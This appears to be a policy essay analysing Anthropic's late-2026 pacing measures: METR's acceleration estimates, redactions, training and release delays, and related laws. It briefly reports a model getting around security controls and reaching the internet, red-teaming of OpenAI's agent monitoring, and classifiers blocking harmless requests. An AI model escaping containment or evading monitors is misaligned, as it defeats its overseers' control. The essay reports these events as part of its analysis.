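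METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and none of it to faster growth in computing power.

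If 80 per cent of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In June, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are barely compatible, and the margin had become very thin by the autumn.

The index has weaknesses. It may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to more dramatic evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of how much a model speeds up their work, and making one researcher faster doesn't speed up a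 whole company by the same amount.

METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published, because METR included models that weren't yet on sale. Its access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which no customer could have done. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

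The finding was also relevant to the RSP, which has a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic later said it had crossed the threshold.

But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

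Protecting trade secrets is a serious reason for redactions, and no rule on redactions would remove it, because the same facts can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. METR could still say how much access it had and which conclusions rested on hidden evidence, so readers know where they are relying on its word. They have to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR had no product to sell and reached a conclusion that a company calling for a slowdown might not have welcomed.

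### What the essay of 30 November paused

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three restrictions. The table draws on Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

| | What Anthropic is holding back | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next generation of models, moved from November to January | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
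| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When its classifiers for misuse have improved |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model that advances the frontier in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training |

Alignment here means getting a model to behave as people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

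The restrictions are narrower than some headlines suggested. Models already on sale remain available, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general release, so Anthropic could still offer limited access, as it did with Mythos Preview. The training delay applies to pretraining, so it doesn't by itself stop the company from developing existing models further.

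For customers, the release pause is the most important of the three. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with very broad blocks and narrowed some of them later. It says it will improve the classifiers before releasing the next model. If it does, biologists and security specialists may see fewer false positives at launch than they did with Fable 5. But Anthropic hasn't said how much better the classifiers must be, or whether it will measure them by the harmful requests they miss, the harmless ones they block, or both.

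Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company in such a close race. METR's figures put the delay in proportion. Even if all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, a year at 1.9 times the old rate would still bring the equivalent of about 1.7 years of earlier progress:

1.9 × (52 − 6) ÷ 52 ≈ 1.7

That exaggerates the effect of the delay, because most other work continues.

The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. If the rule had applied to all three, it would have kept the newest model out of capability research for 42 of those 123 days, while researchers continued to use the previous model. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Tech Trenches complains that the essay doesn't say whether anyone will check that Anthropic observes the wait or publish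 a log. METR's embedded staff are well placed to do so, if Anthropic makes this part of their work.

Tech Trenches also argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay, since outsiders never saw the original schedule. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing is one good piece of evidence that the delay is real. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties. The filing means the delay was less new on 30 November than it seemed, but it also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity.

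The next table applies the earlier tests to each step since 2023.

| Promise | Published | Cost of keeping it | What outsiders can inspect | Legal penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause without safeguards, 2023 | Yes | Potentially very high | Little | None specific to it |
| Risk Reports, February 2026 | Yes, with a fuller private version | Low | METR reviewed some sections | None under the RSP |
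| Embedded evaluators, September | Yes | Staff time and some secrets | METR can report on its own access | None known |
| Training delay, November | Yes, first in the prospectus | At least six weeks | Only with inside access | Securities law covers the prospectus |
| Release pause, November | Yes, without a standard for ending it | Later sales | Anyone can see whether a new model goes on sale | None specific to it |
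| 14-day wait, November | Yes | Low | Only with inside access | None specific to it |

No promise in the table is strong in every column. The release pause is the easiest for outsiders to check, but Anthropic can end it whenever it judges that the classifiers are good enough. The 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to give up the most, and the company removed it before the public ever saw a pause under that rule.

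### OpenAI's and Google's promises

On the day of the September essay, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over the full text of the evaluators' reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

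OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has a rule to halt development in some circumstances, while Anthropic's policy no longer has that rule in the same form. OpenAI's recent delays have mostly come after something went wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's decision in September to delay training after a model got around security controls and reached the internet.

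On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in their own essay that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. They asked other companies to make the same commitment. This is a larger promise than a six-week delay, but much vaguer. The essay gives no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, so nobody could say at what point OpenAI had broken the promise.

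Google has promised less than Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in September that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction but needed work on the details, and he did not match the pledge on evaluators in that post. Constantin reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process that Amodei wanted to slow down.

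### The accord and the laws

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for independent reviews. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company that breaks it risks angering President Trump, which every developer would take seriously after the June export controls.

Several laws go further.

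| | What developers must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, explain major changes, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Undergo audits | |
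| EU rules on general-purpose models | Document models, and for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can still rewrite the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days and follow the existing one in the meantime. Companies can limit the law's effect by keeping their more ambitious promises in a different document. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside the RSP. The law binds Anthropic to the compliance framework, and the company remains free to make and revise more ambitious promises in the RSP. This is a reasonable approach, since a company that faced fines for missing its highest goals would set lower ones. But readers of the RSP may think that California enforces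 more of it than it does.

The penalties differ enormously. In a hypothetical case, a delay would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $200 million, and a regulator would have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a breach. A $1 million fine would add only $200,000 to the expected cost of cheating. The maximum EU fine, $1.5 billion, would add $300 million, making the delay cheaper. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order providers to restrict or withdraw them.

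None of these laws was written for the complaints in the earlier cases. The state laws deal with catastrophic harm, which the unannounced model switching in ChatGPT and Codex did not cause. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a developer that lied about how well its safeguards worked, but not to one that did not disclose a fallback.

The EU's rules come closest, because they require providers to give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A hidden limit on Fable 5's answers about AI development is arguably such a limitation, although Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the policy in the system card. This duty does little for individual subscribers. Lex's argument from Australian consumer law fits the ChatGPT and Codex cases better than any of the AI laws do.

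Amodei wants a federal law that would do more than the state laws. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and evaluators would have a legal right to access similar to that of employees. The government could block a model that crossed a danger threshold without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". That also applies to Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

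A federal law of this kind would give embedded evaluators the legal authority to inspect a company, so they would no longer depend on its permission. thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that risk reports would have much force, because a reluctant company could submit one that met the requirements and revealed little. The proposals are also far from becoming law. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in September.

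### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hold back its competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, called Anthropic's warnings a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluding from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said.

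The stock-market listing revived the charge. At the start of June, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares. It published its first essay on pacing in September and listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest offering on record. It published the second essay 11 days later. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tech Trenches, which argues the case about timing at length, concedes that some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day.

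The timing proves little, because Anthropic released models in September and November and reached a stage of its listing in June, October and November, so almost any essay would have appeared close to a launch or a sale of shares. The rise in the share price suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, or that they thought a reputation for caution was worth more than the delay would cost.

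Whether the rules would protect incumbents depends on how large the compliance costs are relative to each company's resources. Suppose that testing and evaluators cost each frontier developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). That is about 0.02 per cent of what Anthropic raised in November, but 10 per cent of the budget of a rival with $200 million. Rules with fixed costs favour rich companies, even if nobody intends them to. In response, Amodei proposes applying the rules only at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups but not the few about to catch up.

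The waiting period would instead hold back companies at the frontier. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their best model to build another, while smaller developers below the threshold could keep working and narrow the gap. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance to shield themselves from lawsuits, a protection incumbents usually want.

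A leaked draft bill supports the critics better than the timing does. In mid-October, Politico reported on the draft, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state laws.

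Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The company may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have been asking lawmakers for less than it publicly said it wanted. The essay doesn't name a bill that contains its proposals, so the revised draft will be the first real evidence of which explanation is correct.
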